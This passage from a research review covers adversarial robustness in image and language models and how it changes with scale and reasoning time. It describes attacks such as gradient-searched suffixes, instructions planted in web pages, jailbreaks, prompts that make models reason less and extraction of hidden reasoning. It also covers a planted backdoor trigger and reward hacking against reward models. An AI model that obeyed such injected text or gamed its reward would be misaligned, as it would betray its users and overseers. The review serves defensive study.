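In the comparison of 36 models by Zimmerli and colleagues, which included the large version of CLIP, models trained by matching pictures with text had the lowest average attack success rate, at 27.9%. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, attacked the same version of CLIP using its gradients. Its average accuracy on 13 datasets fell from 73.1% to 0.0% when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

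A short period of adversarial training after pretraining makes models much more robust. Mao and colleagues introduced the first such method, TeCoA, in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). They kept the text encoder fixed and trained the image encoder to match attacked images with the correct class captions. This raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. However, the attack was weak. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) gives the setting as two steps of PGD with a limit of 1/255.

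Schlarmann and colleagues proposed a method without labels or captions, called FARE. It trains the new encoder $\phi$ so that, even under attack, its output stays close to what the original encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ produces for the unaltered picture:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

The original encoder has no robustness, but it supplies the representation that adversarial training makes stable. Schlarmann and colleagues ran both methods for two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The next table gives average accuracy on the 13 other datasets.

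| Image encoder | Unaltered | Attack limit 2/255 | Attack limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Robustness learned on ImageNet therefore carried over to datasets that played no part in the adversarial training, but accuracy varied widely around the averages. Under attack at 2/255, the encoder in the last row correctly classified 89.6% of pictures in STL-10, which has ten everyday classes, and 8.2% in a dataset of aircraft models. On PCAM, a medical dataset with two classes, it scored about 50% with and without an attack. Giving every picture the same answer would produce that score, so it is little evidence of robustness.

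Both methods also made CLIP less accurate on unaltered pictures. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, attribute such losses to overfitting on the small dataset used for adversarial training. They kept the new model's features close to the original model's and gained about 5 points of robust accuracy on average over 15 datasets. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) attributes the losses to reliance on class labels. It uses detailed captions instead and reports the best robustness on 12 of 16 datasets. Both remedies preserve or add general information, which supports the view that a model needs broad features to be robust on many tasks.

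A larger system built on CLIP can inherit CLIP's weakness. LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make it output one of six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, by altering 25 pictures for each sentence. With the original encoder, a limit of 2/255 and 10,000 attack steps, they succeeded every time. When they replaced only the image encoder with a robust one, they never succeeded at that limit. Replacing this much smaller component protected LLaVA when the language model's size and broad training had not. The robust encoder protects only against altered pictures, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder needs its own adversarial training.

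### Adversarial pretraining on web data

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used adversarial attacks from the start of pretraining. They trained their model, ΔCLIP, to match captions with attacked pictures from a web collection of more than a billion. To limit computation, they began with small pictures and two steps of PGD, and ended with larger pictures and four steps. The table compares ΔCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet with that of the strongest version of each earlier method.

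| Model | Unaltered | Attack limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% |

ΔCLIP did better than TeCoA and FARE without using ImageNet for adversarial training, as both of them had. Its score is also close to the 62.1% of the best ImageNet classifier on *RobustBench*, although the attacks may not be equally strong. On ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renditions, ΔCLIP scored 81.5% under attack, compared with 41.9% for TeCoA.

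The comparison shows that a model can be both broad and considerably more robust, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. It doesn't show how much of this improvement came from breadth, because ΔCLIP also has more than twice as many parameters as the version of CLIP behind the other models, used larger pictures than TeCoA and FARE, and had far more adversarial training.

Wang and colleagues also used adversarial training when they taught LLaVA to follow instructions about images. This made LLaVA more robust with ΔCLIP as the image encoder, but the training collapsed with ordinary CLIP. They conclude that adversarial pretraining was important for this later stage, which fits what Hendrycks and colleagues found on a much smaller scale.

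### Learning a new task from examples in the input

Through in-context learning, some pretrained models can take on a new task without further training. The model receives a few solved examples along with a new input and works out the answer from them. Two papers from 2026 analyse when this can be robust in linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, consider tasks in which the model has to predict a number. Each task has its own list of $d$ weights $\beta$, and the right answer for an input $x$ is $x\cdot\beta$ plus noise. The model has one layer and sees $N$ examples. The attacker does not alter the input but changes which tasks the model meets, moving the distribution of $\beta$ by a distance of up to $\rho$. The paper bounds the model's average error by

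$$\text{error without an attack} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N} + \text{a term of order } \frac1N,$$

where $m$ is the width of the model's attention heads, the parts that compare the examples with the new input. If the tolerable extra error is fixed, the tolerable $\rho$ grows with $\sqrt m$, so tolerating twice the shift takes heads four times as wide. The number of extra examples needed grows with $\rho^2$.

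The dependence on $m$ is the weak point of this argument. Zhang and colleagues state that a perfectly pretrained model makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits the examples while keeping the weights small. Those predictions depend on the examples, the noise and the spread of the pretraining tasks, but not on $m$. Two perfectly pretrained models with heads of different widths would therefore make the same predictions and be equally robust. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ comes from an assumption in the proof about how sensitivity changes with width, so the theorem does not show that larger models are more robust.

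Their simulations closely follow the predicted pattern. They also tested 21 language models by giving some of the examples wrong labels. Among the models that could do the task at all, larger ones generally tolerated more wrong labels, but one with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 7 billion from the same family. Zhang and colleagues describe this test as qualitative because their theorem covers a different kind of shift.

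*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) considers the more familiar threat, in which the attacker changes the new input but not the examples. Each task has two classes, with inputs normally distributed around opposite centres. All tasks have the same centre $\mu$ and noise pattern $\Sigma$ before being rotated, and the model has to infer each task's rotation from the examples.

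Suppose there are two coordinates before the rotation. The first has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are equally informative on ordinary inputs, but an attacker who can move the input by 0.2 can reverse the second one completely. The best weights for each purpose are

$$w_{\text{standard}} = \Sigma^{-1}\mu \qquad\qquad w_{\text{robust}} = (\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

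where $\tau$ grows with the attacker's limit and is about 0.21 here. The standard rule divides each mean by the variance of its coordinate, so it gives the quiet second coordinate ten times the weight of the first. The robust rule adds $\tau$ to each variance before dividing, which removes most of this preference.

| Rule | Weights, in proportion | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
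| Standard | 1 to 10 | 7.9% | 50% |
| Robust | 1 to 0.54 | 14.6% | 20.5% |

A model pretrained without an attacker learns to find the standard rule, and more tasks and examples only help it find that rule more precisely. Kumano proves that if the coordinates that carry information about the class differ in their noise, the model's robust error stays above the lowest possible value even with unlimited tasks and examples. Unaltered examples cannot close this gap because they contain no information about the attacker's limit. If the noise is the same in every such coordinate, the standard and robust rules point in the same direction and ordinary pretraining is enough.

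Adversarial pretraining on $T$ tasks with $N$ examples each does teach the model the robust rule. Its robust error on a new task exceeds the minimum by an amount on the order of $1/\sqrt T + 1/N$. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- All tasks share the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so a new task is only a new rotation.
- The attacker's limit is smaller than the distance from a class's centre to zero.
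- The model has at least as many layers as there are different noise levels among the informative coordinates.
- Training finds the best parameters within a fixed limit on their size. Kumano proves that gradual training reaches a robust solution only for a special case with two layers.

The condition on layers is sufficient but not always necessary. In a simulation with ten noise levels, an adversarially pretrained model with two layers was already close to the optimum, while a model with ten layers and ordinary pretraining stayed far from it. As in other settings, robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Reaching a given excess error can also take on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples instead of one, much as Schmidt and colleagues found for ordinary training.

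Kumano also tested more realistic six-layer transformers on telling apart two classes of photographs, using classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 77.4% to 67.0%. The experiments were small, and 52.8% is barely better than guessing between two classes. Kumano used generative AI tools for parts of the proofs and reports checking all of them.

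The two papers are compatible because they concern different attackers. A wider model might cope better with unusual tasks, as Zhang and colleagues claim, and still rely on fragile coordinates when someone alters its input. Kumano's theorem rules out the best possible robustness for a model with ordinary pretraining, but size might still help such a model to some extent.

Kumano's result also doesn't show that robustness requires breadth. For any single task in this family, the best robust classifier is just a list of $d$ weights, and a narrow model trained for that task could use it. The advantage of the broadly pretrained transformer is that it can find the right weights for each new task from ordinary examples, without repeating the adversarial training.

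## From 2022: whether larger language models, or longer reasoning, are harder to fool

Most of the experiments so far concern images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. Text does not allow such small changes, because a language model processes it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can only swap, add or remove whole tokens. Threat models for text therefore usually limit where the attacker may write and how much. Many language models can also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so a developer can use more computation on an input without enlarging the model.

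In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had people try to provoke harmful answers from language models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Among models trained with human feedback, harmful answers were harder to provoke from the larger ones, but the other models showed no trend with size.

### Size without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, considered three sizes too few to identify a trend and compared models spanning three orders of magnitude in size. They mainly used Pythia, a family of ten models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the models differ in little besides size. They also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are newer and more capable, but less is known about their training.

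To turn each model into a classifier, they replaced its final layer and trained it on 20,000 examples of one task. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The table gives their worst-case accuracy on unaltered text.

| Task | What the model decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
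| Helpful | which of two conversations shows a more helpful assistant | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | which of two conversations shows a more harmless assistant | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

A spam filter is a typical narrow service, and the smallest model classifies spam nearly as accurately as one 1,500 times its size. Howe and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests, the only task where the model had to write text.

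The attacker could add a short string of tokens to the end of the input. One attack chose the tokens at random, another searched for them without access to the model's parameters, and the strongest used the model's gradients. The attack success rate counts only inputs that the model got right before the attack, so mistakes a small model would make anyway do not count as successful attacks.

Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded on almost every input against the smallest Pythia model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on word lengths, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and Harmless, but not on spam.

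When the task was refusing harmful requests, however, every increase in size made the model more robust. The chat models had already been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues believe the larger ones had learned more from it. This fits the earlier finding that only models trained with human feedback became harder to provoke as they got larger.

Extra computation helped the attacker far more predictably than extra parameters helped the defender. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

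$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b.$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. If $a$ is 1, ten times the computation multiplies the odds by ten. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time would then succeed about 9% of the time with ten times the computation, and about 50% with a hundred times. A success rate measured with one amount of computation is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker who uses more would succeed. In most combinations of model family, task and attack that Howe and colleagues tried, $a$ was smaller for larger models, so extra computation helped the attacker less. The exceptions included one attack on the spam task.

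### Training against the attack

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially, in rounds. In each round, they used the current version of the model to attack 200 training examples and added the attacked examples to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and the clean data.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size, and the gains held when the attack ran for longer than it had in training. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers usually lose some accuracy.

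Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given success rate. But each round requires running the model many times, which takes more computation for a larger model, and the larger models used more overall. Those that began with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

These results suggest that a small classifier can learn to withstand an attack its developers know about. Size mattered more when the attack changed. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models to resist extra text added at the end of an email, then moved the text to 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the extra text came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it.

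The model size needed for robustness to carry over also depended on the task. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, trained against adversarial text at the end of the input, also resisted such text near the end on the spam task, but not on the harder Harmless task.

Training against the random attack instead made small models somewhat harder to fool with the gradient attack, and helped large models less. The gradient attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models had learned a simple rule, such as discounting an odd ending, while the large ones were already past the point where such a rule would help. The researchers did not examine the models' internal workings to check this. Their experiments show that defences sometimes transfer better in larger models, but not whether more general representations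 are the reason.

### When attacker and defender both spend more

If both sides can buy more computation, the balance depends on whose money goes further. For each Pythia model, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation $A$ that an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of spam inputs against the computation $D$ that the defender has spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope $s$ means

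$$A = k\,D^{s}.$$

If the slope were 1, a defender who doubled the training computation would force the attacker to double the attack computation too. The slope was below 1 at every size, which favours the attacker. The main text does not give the exact values, so suppose the slope is 0.8. When the defender doubles $D$, the attacker needs only $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$ times as much computation to keep succeeding 2% of the time, so an attacker who also doubles will succeed more often. After ten doublings on each side, both use 1,024 times as much computation as before, but the attacker needs only 256 times as much to stay at 2%.

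With the same amount of compute used for defence, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, a sufficiently large model could take more compute to attack than to defend. That is a projection beyond the sizes they tested, and at each of those sizes the attacker still had the advantage.

The slope also doesn't show how large $A$ and $D$ are. $A$ is the compute needed to attack one input, while $D$ is the compute spent on a defence that protects all inputs. A spammer who has to attack every email separately spends $A$ each time, but someone who needs only one message to get through spends it once. Part of $A$ also rises with model size, because every step of the attack runs the model. An attack developed on a small substitute would avoid that increase if it also worked on the target model.

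Better training methods could also change the slopes. Howe and colleagues note that generating training examples with the gradient attack takes a lot of compute, and that attacks on a model's internal values take less. But the slope was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

### What a tenfold larger model costs to defend

A company choosing a model may care less about the slope than about the cost of reaching a fixed level of robustness. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) estimates that cost from Howe and colleagues' published data. Canale, the sole author, registered the analysis plan before looking at the results. The paper appeared in October 2026 without peer review.

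The analysis uses eight Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. It measures the computation each one needed before the gradient attack succeeded on at most 10% of spam inputs, with accuracy on unaltered text within 2 points of where it started. The attack had to stay below 10% at the next measurement too. Canale then fitted a power law to this cost,

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha},$$

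where $N$ is the number of parameters, and found $\alpha = 0.60$, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. Pretraining computation is proportional to $N$ in this family, because every Pythia model saw the same amount of text. The defence therefore takes a share of pretraining computation that shrinks as $N^{-0.40}$. For a model ten times larger, the fitted exponents give these changes:

| Quantity | Multiplied by | Range from the 95% interval |
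|---|---|---|
| Computation for the defence | 4.0 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Share of pretraining computation | 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.60 |
| Training examples for the defence | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.49 |

So the larger model takes about four times as much compute to defend, but this is a smaller fraction of its pretraining compute. Across the whole range of models, that fraction fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%. Defending the smallest model took roughly $4\times10^{16}$ operations and defending the largest took roughly $1.4\times10^{18}$, or about 34 times the compute for 340 times the parameters.

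Canale describes this as a case where scaling helps, because the cost is compared with a budget that grows in proportion to model size. That measure makes sense for a developer who is going to build larger models anyway. A company that only wants a robust spam filter would look at the absolute cost, which rises with size, and would also pay more to run a larger filter on every email.

All 16 training runs, two at each model size, reached the target, including those of the 7.6-million-parameter model. On this task and against this attack, robustness required adversarial training but not a large model.

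The exponent is less certain than its interval suggests. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds of training and the largest ones 5, with the attack growing stronger as training went on. Small models therefore spent more rounds facing weak attacks, which probably inflated the compute they needed. If so, the true exponent is higher, and a model ten times larger needs more than four times as much compute. The four smallest models shared a schedule, but the exponent estimated from them alone is 0.25, with an interval from $-0.37$ to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the true exponent is higher.

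On other tasks the estimates were 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for matching passwords and 0.49 for word lengths, though Canale classed the last as undetermined after allowing for the number of analyses. When the models had trained only against random text, none reached the 10% target, even the largest. The gradient attack still succeeded on at least 15% to 35% of inputs, depending on the task.

A power law fitted to small models may also fail to hold for large ones. Canale proves that if the total cost is a sum of several power laws, the local exponent rises with size, because the fastest-growing term makes up an increasing share of the total. Suppose the cost is $9n^{0.4} + n^{1.2}$, where $n$ is the size relative to the smallest model. The local exponent is 0.48 at $n = 1$, where the first term makes up most of the cost, but about 1.05 at $n = 100$ and 1.17 at $n = 1{,}000$. The Pythia data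 curve in this direction, but the curvature is not statistically significant ($p = 0.06$). The largest model in the analysis is small by current standards, so the fit is weak evidence about the most capable systems.

### Larger models with other weaknesses

Outside these classification tasks, the effect of size depends on the attack. Canale's review of earlier work includes a comparison in which model size did not correlate with resistance to harmful requests, within families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In another, larger models failed sooner under attacks that fill the input with examples of bad behaviour. These attacks exploit the ability to pick up patterns from examples, which large models are generally good at. A third study found that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning, or tampering with the training data.

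In a small experiment with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Canale also planted a response that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, then tried to remove it by further training. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough. When they did not, the response remained at four of the five model sizes. The defence depended heavily on whether the defender had anticipated the attack, as it did when attacks appeared in an unexpected position.

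### Models that score text

Some language models only assign scores. A retrieval model scores how relevant a passage is to a search query, and a reward model scores how good an answer is, often to train another model. Both have narrow uses, although developers usually build them from general language models and train them on many subjects.

Robustness is easier to define for such models than for a chatbot, because nobody has to judge whether an output is harmful. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, count most attacks as successful if an irrelevant passage ends up ranked first, or if an answer that people rejected outscores the one they chose.

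They used several kinds of attack. Some made small edits to spelling or wording, chosen at random or by search, and others inserted unrelated sentences or the search query itself. For most of these, adversarial training added a penalty whenever the altered text $x'$ scored higher than the original $x$:

$$w\,\max\{0,\; s(x') - s(x)\}^2$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. If an edit raises a passage's score from 0.4 to 0.7, the penalty is $0.09w$. There is no penalty if the edit lowers the score.

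Training a model against one kind of attack often failed to protect it against others. Training against changed words, for example, gave little protection against inserted text. Tamber and colleagues then trained models on a combination of random edits, gradient-guided edits, inserted text and small changes to the model's internal encoding of words. This could make a model more robust to a particular attack than training on that attack alone, and it also made the models better at their ordinary tasks. Varied attacks make training broader, but a model built for a narrow service can be trained on them without learning any other task.

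A language model trained on a reward model's scores can act as its attacker. It produces many answers and learns to repeat those that score well, so it tends to find flaws in the scoring, a problem known as reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues report that adversarially trained reward models reduced reward hacking and led to better-behaved language models.

They also warn that robustness can look stronger than it is if the attacker's budget is small. Their search attacks ran for up to 512 steps with 256 candidate texts per step, or up to about 131,000 candidates for one input. Comparing model sizes at a much lower budget might show only which models take longer to break.

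### More reasoning on each input

An alternative to adding parameters is to use more compute at inference time, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied the reasoning time of two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did not adversarially train the models for the tasks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

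The simplest tasks were arithmetic and competition-style mathematics problems. The prompt contained a marked passage and an instruction to ignore it. The attacker could write anything in that passage, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Because each goal was an exact answer, it was clear whether an attack had worked.

For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate generally fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Stronger attacks took more reasoning to resist. The success rate did not always fall steadily. When the attacker tried to make the model answer with seven times the correct answer, models that reasoned very little were safe, probably because they could not carry out the instruction. With somewhat more reasoning they could, and attacks succeeded more often until the models reasoned enough to reject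 the instruction.

Zaremba and colleagues found similar results in a web-browsing task, where the attacker added instructions to a page that contained the answer to a question. In most settings, enough reasoning reduced the attacker's success rate to zero. More reasoning also helped in nearly all the mathematics tasks against an attacker who could directly optimise the model's internal encoding of the passage, which ordinary users cannot do. But given enough freedom, that attacker still succeeded almost every time.

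On requests for harmful information, longer reasoning made the models more resistant to a fixed collection of known attacks. It made little difference against an automated attacker that kept revising its requests and usually succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguity in the rules. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request, and the model then gave general information that its policy allowed but the grader counted as a violation. This explanation is plausible, but it means the experiment does not distinguish failures of robustness from disagreements about the rules.

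The researchers also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. After the testers had found 20 successful prompts at each level, the researchers tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
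| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest, and the highest took twice as many attempts to break. The levels in between took almost equal numbers of attempts. In the last row, the top three levels differ by about two prompts out of 80.

Zaremba and colleagues also found that an attacker could sometimes get a model to reason less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Allowing more reasoning made attacks less successful on average, but very long reasoning on a particular input could be a bad sign. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs where the model had reasoned longest than on typical ones. On those inputs, the model seemed to have become stuck in unproductive loops.

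### Reasoning that the attacker can read

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by cutting it off or prompting the model to continue. When they looked only at final answers, the results resembled those for OpenAI's models. From the lowest limit to the highest, one model with 32 billion parameters went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%, and its success at keeping a secret key rose from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning made little difference to how models handled harmful requests.

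Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to their prompts, which told the models not to follow other instructions or reveal the secret. With longer reasoning, the models could identify and apply these rules.

They then examined the reasoning itself, which open models and some commercial services display. Here more computation made every model less robust on average. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something that helps the attacker, the chance of a leak within $L$ tokens is at least

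$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If each token has an independent chance $p = 0.0001$ of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is 1% over 100 tokens but 80% over 16,000. The real risk varies by token, but the chance that a leak has occurred can only grow as the visible text gets longer. As one model with 14 billion parameters reasoned for longer, the share of its reasoning chains free of planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. Its robustness in protecting secret keys fell by roughly 60%.

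How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key is exposed as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, and dangerous instructions there may be as useful as in a final answer. But an attacker who wants to change the final answer gains nothing if the reasoning mentions a planted instruction and the model then ignores it. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction. The steep fall on planted instructions is less alarming than it looks because it measures what the reasoning contains, which may not affect what the model finally does.

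Hiding the reasoning does not remove the risk entirely. Some models can use outside tools while they reason, so a bad step may cause harm before the model answers. Wu and colleagues simulated this with models that had no real tools. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, one model's robustness fell from 100% to about 87%. They also cite a public competition in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

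A code-review service could keep its reasoning private and return only a verdict. Authors then couldn't see how the reviewer had weighed their comments and use that to adjust the next version.

### Whether reasoning needs a robust model to begin with

Longer reasoning helped much less against altered images. On a set of pictures designed to fool a different model, attacks succeeded against OpenAI's image-reading version of o1 46% of the time, and 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning tested. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model can only apply a rule to an input it has read correctly. If an attack has corrupted the model's encoding of a picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong description. They hypothesize that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training, as they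 do after adversarial training.

McDonald and colleagues tested this on three versions of LLaVA, a system that answers questions about pictures. The first had CLIP's ordinary image encoder, the second had the robust encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues made by brief adversarial training, and Wang and colleagues had adversarially trained the third throughout. The picture contained text meant to hijack the answer, and an attacker also altered its pixels by up to 16/255. They ran the attack with and without an instruction telling the model to ignore text in the picture. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps, and a higher loss means the attacker is further from success.

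| Image encoder | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Briefly trained against attacks | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Trained against attacks throughout | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction made a large difference only to the most robust model. Each figure averages just two runs, and that model also has a larger encoder, so this table alone does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

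A second comparison is cleaner because the model's size stayed the same. McDonald and colleagues briefly applied adversarial training to the image encoder of InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters. Longer reasoning made the original model only slightly more robust but helped the modified one much more. In one example, both versions were given an attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The modified model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. The original's mentioned it four times and concluded that it was absent, and the model gave the wrong answer.

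The hypothesis also predicts that less robust models should benefit from extra computation when attacks are weaker, because the altered inputs are closer to ordinary ones. McDonald and colleagues found this too. Their evidence comes from models that read images, and it remains to be shown that text attacks work the same way. Reading a sentence correctly may be easier for a model than reading an altered photograph, which would explain why longer reasoning helped OpenAI's models on text without any special preparation.

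### Whether longer reasoning is more general

These experiments are the most direct evidence that robustness depends on general reasoning. Longer reasoning helped on tasks involving arithmetic, web pages and secret keys, even though the parameters stayed the same and the developers did not train the models against the attacks. In one transcript from Zaremba and colleagues, o1 considers answering 42, recalls that the suggestion came from the passage it was supposed to ignore, and works out the correct product, apparently by applying a rule to an unfamiliar case.

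But attacks on the arithmetic task can be stopped without reasoning. The attacker's text is confined to a marked passage, so a few lines of code could block every attack by deleting that passage before the model sees it. The experiments show that reasoning can protect a model, but not that it is necessary for that protection.

The web-browsing task is harder to solve in this way because the attacker's instruction is on the same page as the answer, so the model has to decide which text is information and which is a command. But the attacker only added commands. If the attacker had changed the facts, more reasoning about that page might not have helped, because the model would have needed another source to check them against.

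Extra computation may also make a model more robust without improving its reasoning. In some of their experiments, McDonald and colleagues added computation simply by repeating a security instruction in the prompt, and this made the already robust models harder to attack. Repetition may strengthen an instruction's influence on the answer without any step-by-step thought.

Zaremba and colleagues give four requirements for a safe model. It must be able to separate instructions from other text, its developers must have written adequate rules, it must know those rules, and it must apply them correctly to new cases. They present longer reasoning as helping only with the last. Applying rules to new cases is still a fairly general ability, since a new case may be unlike anything in training.

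A code reviewer that looks for the check a comment describes has to understand how data moves through the program, which takes more than following a rule about comments. But a conventional program-analysis tool, which ignores comments, can trace the same data path for many common kinds of flaw.

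## From 2023: what attackers have shown about narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could consist of many bounded services. People would build a separate service for each kind of task, such as translating text or designing a machine, and each would deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The whole collection, including services that develop new services, would have general ability, so no single system would need it.

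Drexler lists adversarial manipulation among the conventional risks of AI, but an opponent may also make it hard for a service to stay narrow. A service trained on ordinary inputs learns whichever predictive cues are easiest to learn. Once an opponent controls one of those cues, the cue stops being reliable, and the developers retrain the service to ignore it. The service then relies on the next easiest cue, until the opponent learns to fake that one too. The only cue an opponent can never fake is one that can't change without changing the right answer. For a code reviewer, that is what the code does when it runs. If this argument is right, the service eventually has to work out what its input means, and for emails or code that may take broad knowledge.

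The argument provably holds for some tasks, such as the one in which Nakkiran's attacker erases a faint copy of the label. It can fail elsewhere, because the attacker may run out of things to alter or the next attack may not be worth the effort. Understanding meaning can also require only narrow knowledge. In the board game Go, whether a player is about to lose a group of stones depends only on the board and the rules, so knowledge of the outside world would not help.

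### Go programs that lose to weak players

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of connected enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years. They learn by playing against themselves, which could help them find and fix their own weaknesses.

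Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Given a position, KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program uses the network to search possible continuations before it moves. More search makes it stronger, much as longer reasoning can help a language model.

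The attacker was a second Go program, which could only make legal moves. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, but they had no access to its parameters. They trained the attacker in games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the attacker started to win. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

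The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. The rule barely affected KataGo's strength, since the version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it.

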